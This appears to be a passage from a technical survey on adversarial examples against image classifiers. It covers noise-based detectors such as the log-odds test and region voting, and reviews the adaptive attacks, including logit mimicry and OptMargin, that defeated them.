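Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied the natural image instead. They wanted to know why random noise so rarely reveals an adversarial input close by. Their Theorem 1 assumes a flat boundary at distance d from an input with N coordinates, and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r ≥ d. The probability that the noise changes the label is then at most

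½ (1 − d²/r²)^(N/2)

In the proof, the part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap that fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(r² − d²). The bound is the volume of that half-ball divided by the volume of the full ball. With N = 3,072 and noise twice as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁹². With noise ten times as long as that distance, it is about 10⁻⁷.

The effect behind the theorem is called concentration of measure. A random vector with many independent coordinates has a nearly fixed length, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations mostly cancel. It is also nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, because its component in that direction is a tiny part of its length.

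To test this on real classifiers, Sutton and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to separate pairs of classes from three datasets, and used two pre-trained ImageNet networks. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient once and looked for the shortest step along it that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of that step's length. They counted an image as susceptible to noise if at least one of the 2,000 changed its label. The table shows their results on test images, with medians over selected pairs of classes in the first three rows.

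| Dataset | Images with a successful attack | Noise 2 times as long | Noise 5 times as long | Noise 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

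Even the susceptible images could have wide vote margins. In one CIFAR-10 example, an attack of length 1.94 changed the label from cat to aeroplane. Random noise ten times as long changed the label on 83 of 2,000 copies, leaving a vote margin of 0.917. For an aeroplane image attacked with a perturbation of length 0.39, the label changed on only four copies.

The flat-boundary bound doesn't fit all of these figures. If the nearest boundary lay exactly where the attack crossed it, noise ten times as long should change the label of at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but it changed 41% of them. This must be partly because the attack followed a single gradient, which gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. For the cat, 83 changed labels would put a flat boundary about 0.61 away, less than a third of the attack's length.

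Sutton and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training and found that most images remained vulnerable to attack and that strong noise lowered accuracy. However, they measured attacks on the base classifier, not on the smoothing vote, which relies on noise training to stay accurate.

### The length of the noise and its reach

Gaussian noise of level σ on an image with N coordinates has a length of about σ√N, but it moves the image only about σ in any one direction. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97. A flat boundary at a distance of 1.0 is still four standard deviations away, so only about three in 100,000 noisy copies cross it.

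The same conversion makes the ImageNet results less surprising. Noise ten times as long as an attack reaches only 10/√N times the attack's length in any one direction, which is 18% of that length on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% on ImageNet. ImageNet noise would have to be 388 times as long as the attack to reach as far in one direction.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with N. This holds when the length of the noise stays fixed as N grows, because the noise then moves the image less in any one direction. Smoothing instead fixes σ, and they note that Gaussian noise behaves like noise from a ball whose radius grows with √N. Substituting r = σ√N into their bound gives a limit of ½ exp(−d²/2σ²), which does not depend on N. With σ = 0.25 and a flat boundary 0.50 away, 2.3% of noisy copies change label whether the image has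 3,072 coordinates or 150,528.

Their analysis also includes a case without the exponential decline. If two classes fill the two halves of a ball and touch with no gap, the chance that noise of a fixed length changes a label does not approach zero as N grows. Most points in each half lie within about 1/√N of the flat face, and the distance that the noise typically moves a point toward or away from that face shrinks at the same rate.

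A margin test works only if clean images keep their labels under random noise and adversarial images lose theirs under the same noise. Noise rarely changes the label of a clean image, which keeps false alarms down. The noise doesn't have to find the adversarial input near a clean image. Bell and colleagues measured the effect of noise on the labels of adversarial images. Sutton and colleagues infer that random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label of an attacked image, but Dziedzic and Krishnan restored most labels in practice. Curvature can account for this disagreement.

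### How slight bending changes the vote

The length of the noise matters again once the boundary bends. Suppose the boundary curves away from the natural image in every direction along its surface. Noise moves a copy by about σ in each of those directions, and every such move leaves the boundary a little further from the natural side. Added together, the moves push the boundary back by about

s = ½ σ²K

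where K is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. On an image with 3,072 coordinates, K = 8 needs an average curvature of only 0.0026. Over a distance of 1 in any single direction, such a boundary departs from a flat one by 0.0013, yet at σ = 0.25 the shift s is 0.25, as large as the reach of the noise.

An adversarial image 0.02 past this boundary keeps its wrong label on about Φ((0.02 − 0.25)/0.25) = 18% of copies, compared with 53% for a flat boundary. A clean image 0.60 away keeps its label on 99.97% of copies, compared with 99.2% for a flat boundary. The bend also reproduces the sudden drop in persistence. An image 0.02 past the boundary has a 0.7-persistence of 0.031, while an image 0.02 before it keeps at least 70% of the vote at every noise level.

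In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found evidence that favours gentle bending of the boundary over narrow spikes. They studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images on residual networks, a common type of image classifier. For each image, they found the direction with the nearest boundary, then the nearest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in random mixtures of those directions. This distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, although the boundary was occasionally much further away.

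In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near natural images bent away from them on average, as the calculation assumes. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, made the boundary flatter and moved it further away. On such a network, the vote should depend more on distance to the boundary, and curvature should help a defender less.

Paiton and colleagues take their results as evidence against the older ideas that adversarial inputs are isolated points and that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. They attribute the second idea to Yu and colleagues, whose account of small pockets appeared in the previous section. But 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available. A region can be broad in those 50 while most noisy copies still fall outside it because its boundary bends slightly in the others. Their measurements therefore count against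 isolated pockets but don't contradict the low persistence of adversarial images.

### How far newer models keep their labels

How well the labels of clean images survive noise depends strongly on the model. *HOLE* (2025) reports that noise at σ = 0.1 lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 63.0%, but lowers a vision transformer's by only 4.5 points, to 91.5%. Accuracy on single noisy copies equals the average vote share of the correct label, so a margin test at that noise level would raise many false alarms on the ResNet-50 and far fewer on the transformer.

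Noise resistance also varies among transformers. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares many pre-trained models and finds that larger patches, lower input resolution and average pooling help labels survive Gaussian noise. Transformers trained on labelled images do better than those trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions. For CLIP models, *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that strong noise disrupts adversarial images more than clean ones, while weak noise helps little. A later section discusses this complication.

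In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast between natural and manipulated images in medical transformers. They altered retinal photographs so that the network's internal representation of each one resembled that of an image from another class, which reduced accuracy on one dataset from 81% to about 5%. The altered images were much more sensitive to Gaussian noise than the originals, so they propose flagging any image whose label changes after a single addition of noise. They describe the detector as reliable over a broad range of noise levels but report no detection or false positive rates, so the result supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

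### What a wide vote says about the nearest adversarial input

A wide vote margin limits how much of the noise falls in other labels' regions. This gives a certified radius for the smoothed classifier g, but it gives a distance to the boundary of the base classifier f only if that boundary is flat or nearly so. The boundary of f can be close even when the vote is unanimous. If all 2,000 noisy copies of an image keep its label, the true vote share is at least 0.9985 with 95% confidence, which puts a flat boundary at least 2.97σ away. In the ImageNet experiment of Sutton and colleagues, σ was only 2.6% of the attack's length, so a unanimous vote ruled out flat boundaries closer than 8% of that length. The successful attack went much farther than that, so the two results are compatible.

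If the boundary isn't flat, a wide vote margin doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between an image and the nearest input that f mislabels. Suppose the only region near an image that f mislabels is a sheet 0.001 thick, 0.10 away. At σ = 0.25, about 0.15% of the noisy copies fall in the sheet, so g's label is certified to a radius of 0.74, but a perturbation barely longer than 0.10 fools f.

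## The log-odds test of 2019 and the attacks that defeated it

A vote records which label comes first on each noisy copy, but not how far ahead it was. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector that keeps this information. It compares the classifier's raw class scores with and without noise and flags the input if noise moves the scores too far towards another label. Scores can shift a long way before any copy changes its label, so in principle this test can catch adversarial inputs whose wrong label wins the vote by a wide margin.

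### From scores to a decision

Write z_c(x) for the logit, or raw score, of label c. Let y be the label that the base classifier gives to x itself, and let k be any other label. The difference z_k(x) − z_y(x) is the log-odds of k against y, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the network assigns to the two labels. It is negative, since y has the highest score. The test measures how much it changes on average when the defender adds noise:

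Δ_k(x) = E[ z_k(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] − [ z_k(x) − z_y(x) ]

A positive shift means that noise brings k closer to y or pushes it into the lead.

Some pairs of labels shift more than others even on clean images. Noise may easily make a cat look more like a dog, but rarely more like a truck. Roth and colleagues therefore standardise the shift separately for each pair:

S_k(x) = ( Δ_k(x) − μ_yk ) / ν_yk

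Here μ_yk and ν_yk are the mean and standard deviation of the shift over clean training images of class y and many draws of noise. Suppose the shift from cat to dog has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the shift from cat to truck has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. A shift of 2 then gives an ordinary standardised score of 1 for dog but an unusual score of 8 for truck.

The detector flags the input if S_k(x) reaches a threshold τ_yk for at least one label k. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out clean and adversarial images to maximize the detection rate while keeping the false positive rate below 1%, or below 5% in some later experiments.

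The same scores can suggest the original label. The simplest correction picks the label whose score exceeds its threshold by the most. If an image labelled "dog" scores 5.0 for cat against a threshold of 2.0, and 2.5 for deer against a threshold of 2.2, the detector flags it and relabels it "cat". Roth and colleagues got better results by training a small logistic regression model on the scores of adversarial images, and the accuracies they report come from that model.

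The test used 256 noisy copies of the image for each of several types and strengths of noise. Each type and strength gave a separate result, and a majority vote decided whether to flag the image. A single well-chosen type of noise with fewer copies worked nearly as well and was about ten times faster.

### Why the test responds to curvature

The log-odds shift and the vote margin depend on different properties of the classifier. If the classifier is linear, the increases and decreases in the score difference caused by zero-mean noise cancel on average, so the average shift is zero at every input. At σ = 0.25, an input 0.02 past a flat boundary has a nearly tied vote, but its average log-odds shift is the same as a clean input's far from the boundary.

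The log-odds test can therefore work only where the scores curve. For Gaussian noise and gentle curvature,

Δ_k(x) ≈ ½σ² × (the sum of the second derivatives of z_k − z_y over all coordinates)

This is the same effect that pushed a curved boundary back by ½σ²K in the previous section. It also fits the high curvature that Dziedzic and Krishnan measured at adversarial images.

### Detection rates in the original experiments

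Roth and colleagues mainly attacked their networks with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attack did not take the detector into account.

| Dataset | Network | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer convolutional | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer convolutional | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
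| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Varying the number of PGD steps between 10 and 1,000 made almost no difference. The test also worked against other attacks on the seven-layer network. It detected 96.1% of ℓ2 PGD images with a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner images with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

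After correction, the WideResNet labelled 92.7% of PGD images correctly, compared with 2.6% without the defence. An adversarially trained WideResNet labelled 55.2% correctly, and its accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 87.3% against 96.0%. But the comparison favours the log-odds test, because the attack targeted the whole defence of the adversarially trained network but only the classifier of the other network, leaving out the detector and the correction.

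### Adversarial images further from the boundary than natural ones

Roth and colleagues checked whether the test worked simply because adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary. They used DeepFool to estimate each image's distance to the nearest boundary, and the mean was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones. On the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version, the label changed on average 43% of the way along, so more than half of the line typically lay past the crossing.

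If the decision boundary were flat, an adversarial image at a distance of 0.37 from it would have a larger vote margin than a natural image at 0.27. At σ = 0.25, the margins would be 0.86 and 0.72, so a test that flags small margins would flag the natural image first.

These distances depend on the attack. Roth and colleagues used PGD with its full perturbation budget, which they had set at the smallest value that fooled the network on almost all images. Most images need a smaller perturbation, so PGD usually went well past the decision boundary, whereas DeepFool would have stopped just after crossing it. The measurements rule out closeness to the boundary as the reason the test caught these PGD images, but closeness could still explain why it catches attacks that stop early.

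### The adversarial cone

Roth and colleagues propose instead that adversarial images lie in an "adversarial cone". To look for one, they followed the line from a natural image through its adversarial version and took sideways steps off the line in random directions. At each point, they averaged the probability the network gave to the original label. This probability was low at the adversarial image but rose with sideways steps in most directions, so the region of low probability along the line was cone-shaped. Random noise moves an image almost entirely sideways, so it tends to carry the image out of the cone and raise the original label's score.

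The scores would most naturally move towards the original image's label. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarial image was only 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. Bell and colleagues later inferred similar cones from how little noise adversarial images could withstand.

Despite the cone, noise never made the original label the most probable one in the experiment of Roth and colleagues, though it raised that label's probability faster than that of any other rival to the adversarial label. A majority vote would not have recovered the original label, so they used noise only to measure how the scores move. Dziedzic and Krishnan did recover most labels with noise, but from attacks tuned to stay as close as possible to the original image.

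The scores can also shift because the attack drives them to extremes. The network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features. Roth and colleagues found that PGD moved these features much further than random noise of the same length, and mostly in the direction that favours the wrong label over the original one. When they added noise to the adversarial image, the features moved along that direction much more than when they added noise to a natural image.

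### Instability and excess confidence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences and defeated all of them. For the log-odds test, they first rewrote the shift as a sum of two terms:

Δ_k(x) = E[ z_k(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + [ z_y(x) − z_k(x) ]

The first term, the average lead of k over y under noise, measures instability and is large if noise often changes the label to k. The second term, y's lead over k without noise, measures confidence. When k is the runner-up, this term is the logit margin. The sum of the two terms is large when y's lead shrinks a lot under noise, either because k overtakes y or because y's lead was very large to begin with.

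The table uses invented figures for a single rival label and a detector that flags shifts above 4.

| Input | Lead of y without noise | Average lead of y under noise | Shift | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 | No |
| Smallest-change attack | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Full-budget PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | 35 | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Attack with ordinary scores | 10 | 7 | 3 | No |

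A smallest-change attack keeps confidence low but stops so near the boundary that the label is unstable. PGD maximises the loss, which pushes the wrong label's lead far above the lead on a clean image. In the table, the wrong label on the PGD image still leads by 12 under noise and would probably win nearly every vote. A vote-margin test would therefore accept an image that the log-odds test flags.

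In a linear classifier, the two terms always cancel. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, an input's distance from the boundary determines both the model's confidence and the input's resistance to noise. A deep network, however, can be extremely confident at a point and much less confident in most of the space around it.

Another result from the original paper fits this account. Roth and colleagues weakened their attack, by lowering the budget or randomly discarding part of the perturbation, and found that weaker attacks were harder to detect. If closeness to the boundary were the main signal, weaker attacks should have been easier to detect, because they end nearer to it. However, stronger PGD attacks do produce more extreme scores.

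### Why averaging the attack over noise was not enough

Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. Since they expected the attacker to look for perturbations that survive noise, they ran PGD on the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. The technique is called expectation over transformation. For a loss L and noise draws η₁ to η_n, each step follows the average gradient:

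∇ E[ L(x + δ + η) ] ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇L(x + δ + η_i)

On the WideResNet, the detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. It was 75.5% on the seven-layer network and 81.3% on the four-layer one. Sending gradients through the detector itself worked less well than averaging over noise. A detection rate of 71.4% looked strong at the time because Carlini and Wagner had cut the rate of an earlier detector, which randomly switched off parts of the network, to 2% in a comparable setting.

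Averaging makes the wrong label more stable, but the loss still falls as confidence in that label rises on each copy. The wrong label's lead therefore grows both with and without noise, and the gap between the two leads can remain large.

A defence that only classifies noisy copies is easier to attack, because a more confident error on those copies helps the attacker. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined one such system. It adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to ten copies of the image, cleans each copy with a generative model and averages the class probabilities. Its developers had reported 69.7% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. An attack averaged over 200 draws of noise reduced that to 33.7%.

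### Matching the scores of a real image

Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match those of x_t:

minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖²

If the attack meets this goal, the classifier gives the attacked image the wrong label with ordinary confidence, because a real image produced the same scores. The test used a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and the code that Roth and colleagues had released. The attack fooled the classifier every time. A detector with one type of noise caught 17% of the attacked images, and a detector with ten types caught 10%. The larger detector runs more tests, so each test must flag fewer images to keep the overall false positive rate the same.

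This attack added no noise during the optimisation. Just limiting confidence removed most of the signal, which suggests that the original detection rates came more from PGD's extreme scores than from any instability that adversarial images share.

Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching goal over noisy copies of the image, so that attacked images had to produce ordinary scores both with and without noise. The detector caught 0% of them, which is below its false positive rate, so by this statistic the attacked images looked more normal than clean ones. That is plausible because noise usually slightly narrows the gap between a clean image's top score and the others, while this attack is optimized for the same scores on every copy.

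### Imitating the average image of a class

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently developed a similar attack called logit mimicry. For each class, they average the logits over clean images and, separately, over noisy copies of those images. The attacker then minimises a weighted sum of the distances from the attacked image's logits to the target class's two averages.

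They tested it on a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives the log-odds test's detection rate at a false positive rate of 5%. Noise levels are on a pixel scale of −1 to 1. The ordinary attack is designed to cause a high-confidence error.

| Noise level | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
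| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The last row supports the explanation based on confidence. Noise at level 10, clipped to the allowed range, leaves almost nothing of the picture, so the average scores under noise should be nearly the same for every image. The test still caught 98.6% of ordinary attacks, so at this noise level it must have relied almost entirely on the scores without noise. It also caught 88.2% of attacks averaged over noise, because the averaging did not stop those scores from becoming extreme.

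Detection of the averaged attack also depends heavily on the threshold. At noise level 0.1, the detection rate fell from 48.8% to 3.6% when Hosseini and colleagues lowered the false positive rate from 5% to 1%.

They also repeated the cone experiment. Carlini–Wagner images had a cone, and the original label even became the most probable over a range of noise levels. Mimicry images had no cone and withstood noise almost as well as clean images, and the original label was not the most probable at any noise level. The cone is therefore a property of images made by particular attacks, and an attacker can find adversarial images without one within the same budget.

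### Retraining the detector

A defender could respond by training a detector on the new attack. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that takes as input the logits of the image and its average logits under noise. When trained on ordinary attacks, the network detected them better than the log-odds test did, but it caught at most 1.6% of mimicry images at a false positive rate of 5%. It caught 62.7% of mimicry images after being trained on them.

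They then attacked the new detector by adding its loss to the mimicry objective, and its detection rate fell to 1.7%. Next, they alternated between attacking and retraining the detector for 25 rounds. The final version detected 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images but only 2.9% of images made to fool it. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot reliably separate clean and adversarial images. Their evidence comes from one network and one dataset, but the attack succeeded at every stage.

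Detectors that examine the image itself have done better, but still not well. The verifier in *Learning to Verify*, a second classifier trained on attacks that target it, detected 39% of adaptive PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of about 5%. It detected only 3% of the adversarial images from an ℓ2 attack it was not trained on.

An attack built for one detector may also fail against another even if the second is not secure. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) presents a detector that measures how close the network is to linear around an input, and reports that the attack on the log-odds test weakens this detector only slightly. Tramèr and colleagues had warned against this kind of evidence. They found that many papers reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

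### Attackers who cannot see the network

The attacks so far assume that the attacker has the network's weights. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, against attackers who can only submit images and read the labels. These attackers query the defended system to label a set of images, train a substitute network on them, create adversarial images that fool the substitute, and submit those to the real system.

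Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defence raised the percentage of adversarial images that the system handled correctly. On CIFAR-10, the log-odds test raised it by an average of 19.3 percentage points across attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data. Against the attacker with all the training data, the gain was 31.9 points, and only one other of the nine defences gained more than 25 points on that dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the average gain was 2.3 points.

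Part of the benefit on CIFAR-10 may come from withholding labels, because when the detector flags a query, the attacker gets no class label to train the substitute on. Mahmood and colleagues stress that this helps only if the detector is accurate and rarely flags clean images. An attacker who already has a good copy of the network doesn't need those labels and can use score matching directly.

### A plausibility check that the test passed

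*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge detection claims without designing an attack. Tramèr proves that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2, although that classifier may take impractically long to run.

The new classifier first runs the detector on an input that may have moved by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for another that the detector accepts and returns that input's label. The search must succeed because the original image is within ε/2 and a robust detector accepts it with the right label. Every input in the search is within ε of the original, so a robust detector never accepts one with a wrong label.

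A detector that claims to handle 8/255 can therefore be compared with the best classifiers at 4/255, which reached 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time. Tramèr adds up a detector's false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors, then subtracts the total from 100%. For the log-odds test he gets at least 66%, which matches the test's results against the adaptive attack on the seven-layer network. This is below 79%, so the claim did not imply a breakthrough, but twelve of the fourteen detection papers he surveyed made at least one claim that implied one.

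The check would have raised doubts about the paper's headline result. The WideResNet had 0.2% false positives, 0.9% missed attacks and 3.8% ordinary errors, which leaves 95.1%. If that figure were robustness to every attack, the classifier would be far better than any known in 2021. The result for the adaptive attack was plausible by this measure, but it was a wrong estimate of the worst case, because a better attack had already reduced detection to zero.

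### Noise on robustly trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the log-odds test on an adversarially trained network. Their attack would probably work less well there, because adversarial training makes it hard to match the scores of an image from another class with a small perturbation. They leave it to later work to find out how well the test performs on such networks and whether a better attack exists.

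Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) provide related evidence in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, although they looked only at labels, not the log-odds statistic. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, added random noise of up to the same size to each pixel value and measured accuracy again. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training. FAB, a refinement of DeepFool, searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Square queries the network repeatedly and stops at the first success.

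| Attack | Ordinary network, before noise | After noise | TRADES network, before noise | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.8% | 74.6% | 58.2% | 65.5% |
| Square | 0.4% | 56.4% | 59.5% | 67.8% |
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.4% | 53.6% | 69.3% |

Noise undid many attacks that stop early, but almost no PGD attacks on either network. On the ordinary network, FAB fooled the classifier on nearly all the images it normally gets right, and noise undid about 89% of those attacks. On the TRADES network, noise undid about half of FAB's successful attacks. The corresponding figures for DeepFool were 78% and 27%. An instability test therefore has less instability to detect on a robust network, which is consistent with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training. These figures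 leave out the confidence term, so they don't show how the full log-odds test would perform.

Since random noise did little against PGD, Wu and colleagues replaced it with a calculated perturbation. Their defence starts at a random point near the input and moves in the direction that increases the loss for all labels at once. They expected this to weaken the wrong labels first, because adversarial training stabilises the correct one. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the defence raised the accuracy of the strongest network they tested from 66.2% to 72.7%.

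Most of those attacks targeted the network without the added defence. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and designed an attack on the whole system, averaging over four random starting points at each step. A leading robust network was then 61.0% accurate with the defence and 63.0% accurate without it. On two other robust networks, the defence changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

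## From region voting to a two-sided test, 2017 to 2020

Roth and colleagues used noise to examine raw scores, while other researchers counted labels. Their work began in 2017 with a majority vote over random points around an image. By 2019 it had led to a detector that required an image to keep its label under random noise but lose it quickly under a deliberate attack.

### A vote over a cube

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, used three Carlini–Wagner attacks to alter one handwritten 0 from MNIST to try to make a network label it as each of the other nine digits. They then classified 10,000 random points around the original and each attacked image. The network labelled almost all the points around the original as 0, and it also labelled a majority of the points around most of the attacked images as 0.

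They therefore replaced the label of the image with the most common label in a cube around it:

B(x, r) = { y : |y_j − x_j| ≤ r and 0 ≤ y_j ≤ 1 for every coordinate j }

Their region-based classifier draws 1,000 points uniformly from the cube, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most common label. It works with an existing network without retraining. It amounts to smoothing with uniform noise, and Cohen and colleagues later listed it among the heuristic methods that preceded theirs and offered no guarantees.

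Cao and Gong chose r without using any adversarial images. They increased it from 0 in steps of 0.01 as long as the vote stayed at least as accurate as the ordinary classifier on 5,000 clean images. This gave r = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.17 and 0.012 per coordinate. Accuracy on clean test images was the same with and without the vote: 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

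The system returns the winning label and never flags an input. Cao and Gong argued that a person would have to label whatever a detector flagged, which is impractical for something like a self-driving car. A defender who wants to flag inputs can compare the winning label with f(x).

The table shows how often several attacks still fooled the region-based classifier. A targeted attack had to make the classifier output one chosen label, while an untargeted attack succeeded with any of the nine wrong labels. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount.

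| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| JSMA | 53% | 98% | 78% | 100% |

Against the ordinary classifiers, all of these attacks succeeded every time except the targeted fast gradient sign method, which succeeded 38% and 72% of the time. The vote worked best against the attacks that made the smallest changes because, according to Cao and Gong, larger perturbations tend to end further past the boundary.

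They also attacked their own defence. One attack lengthened a Carlini–Wagner perturbation. Its targeted success rate peaked at 64% on MNIST, when the perturbation was doubled, and at 85% on CIFAR-10, when it was multiplied by 2.8. Lengthening it further lowered the success rate, because the image passed through the target class into a third one. Raising the Carlini–Wagner confidence setting κ worked better. It reached 100% success with perturbations 70% longer on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, although some of the MNIST images then looked like a different digit to humans too.

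An untargeted attacker who chose the best κ for each image, or used DeepFool instead, also succeeded every time. The average perturbation was only 17% larger than against the ordinary classifier on MNIST, and 73% larger on CIFAR-10. The defence still met Cao and Gong's standard for effectiveness, since it forced attackers to use larger perturbations without lowering clean accuracy. But the vote could not reliably expose attackers who were willing to use them.

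### Attacking the vote directly

All of these attacks targeted the base classifier, in the hope that the result would also win the vote. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, included the vote in the attack. Their method, OptMargin, makes 20 copies of the attacked image x′. It adds a different fixed vector v_i to each of 19 copies, leaves the last one unchanged, and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel all 20:

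minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀)

ℓ_i = max( true label's logit at x′ + v_i − highest other logit at x′ + v_i, 0 )

The 19 vectors are random and perpendicular to one another. They are about 1.7 times as long as the defender's typical noise on MNIST and 2.7 times as long on CIFAR-10, which helps make up for their small number.

He and colleagues tested the attack on region-based classifiers that took 100 votes per image. They compared the attack with Carlini–Wagner at κ = 0, which minimizes the change to the image.

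| Network | Accuracy on clean images | After smallest-change attack | After OptMargin | Extra perturbation length for OptMargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99% | 95% | 1% | 116% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100% | 89% | 10% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93% | 71% | 5% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 86% | 79% | 5% | 7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 66% | 64% | 16% | 92% |

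If the boundary were flat, the attacked image would have to lie far enough past it that none of the 19 vectors carried it back. On average, this takes 1.84 times the distance that one vector typically covers in a single direction, which is an extra ℓ2 length of 0.058 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on MNIST. The measured extra length on CIFAR-10 was 0.066 for the ordinary network and 0.054 for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, the attack needed more than four times the flat-boundary figure.

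The CIFAR-10 match is compatible with the 71% accuracy after the smallest-change attack. The slight bending described earlier can return the vote to the original class for an image that has barely crossed the boundary, but it makes OptMargin only slightly harder to carry out.

These results give the winning label but not its margin. Warren He and colleagues found that OptMargin images were still less stable under random noise than clean images, so a strict margin threshold might have flagged some of them. An attacker could respond by using longer vectors or more of them.

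### Distances in a thousand directions

To find the remaining differences, He and colleagues measured how far each image lay from the boundary in many random directions. They moved away from the image in small steps until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. They used 1,000 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10 and the maximum of 784 on MNIST, each both forwards and backwards.

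These distances contain much the same information as votes at many noise levels. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on an image with N coordinates has a length of about σ√N. If the label changes only once along each random direction, the fraction of directions in which it has not changed by that distance is therefore close to the vote share at σ. The median distance divided by √N is then roughly the image's 0.5-persistence.

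Adversarial images made with the smallest change lay close to the decision boundary in most directions, usually with the original class on the other side. OptMargin images lay further from it. On MNIST, no threshold on the minimum or median distance separated them cleanly from natural images, so He and colleagues trained a small neural network. Its inputs were the sorted distances and the fractions of directions that led to the one, two and three most common neighbouring classes.

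| Network under attack | Attack used to train the detector | Clean images flagged | Smallest-change images missed | OptMargin images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | Smallest-change | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
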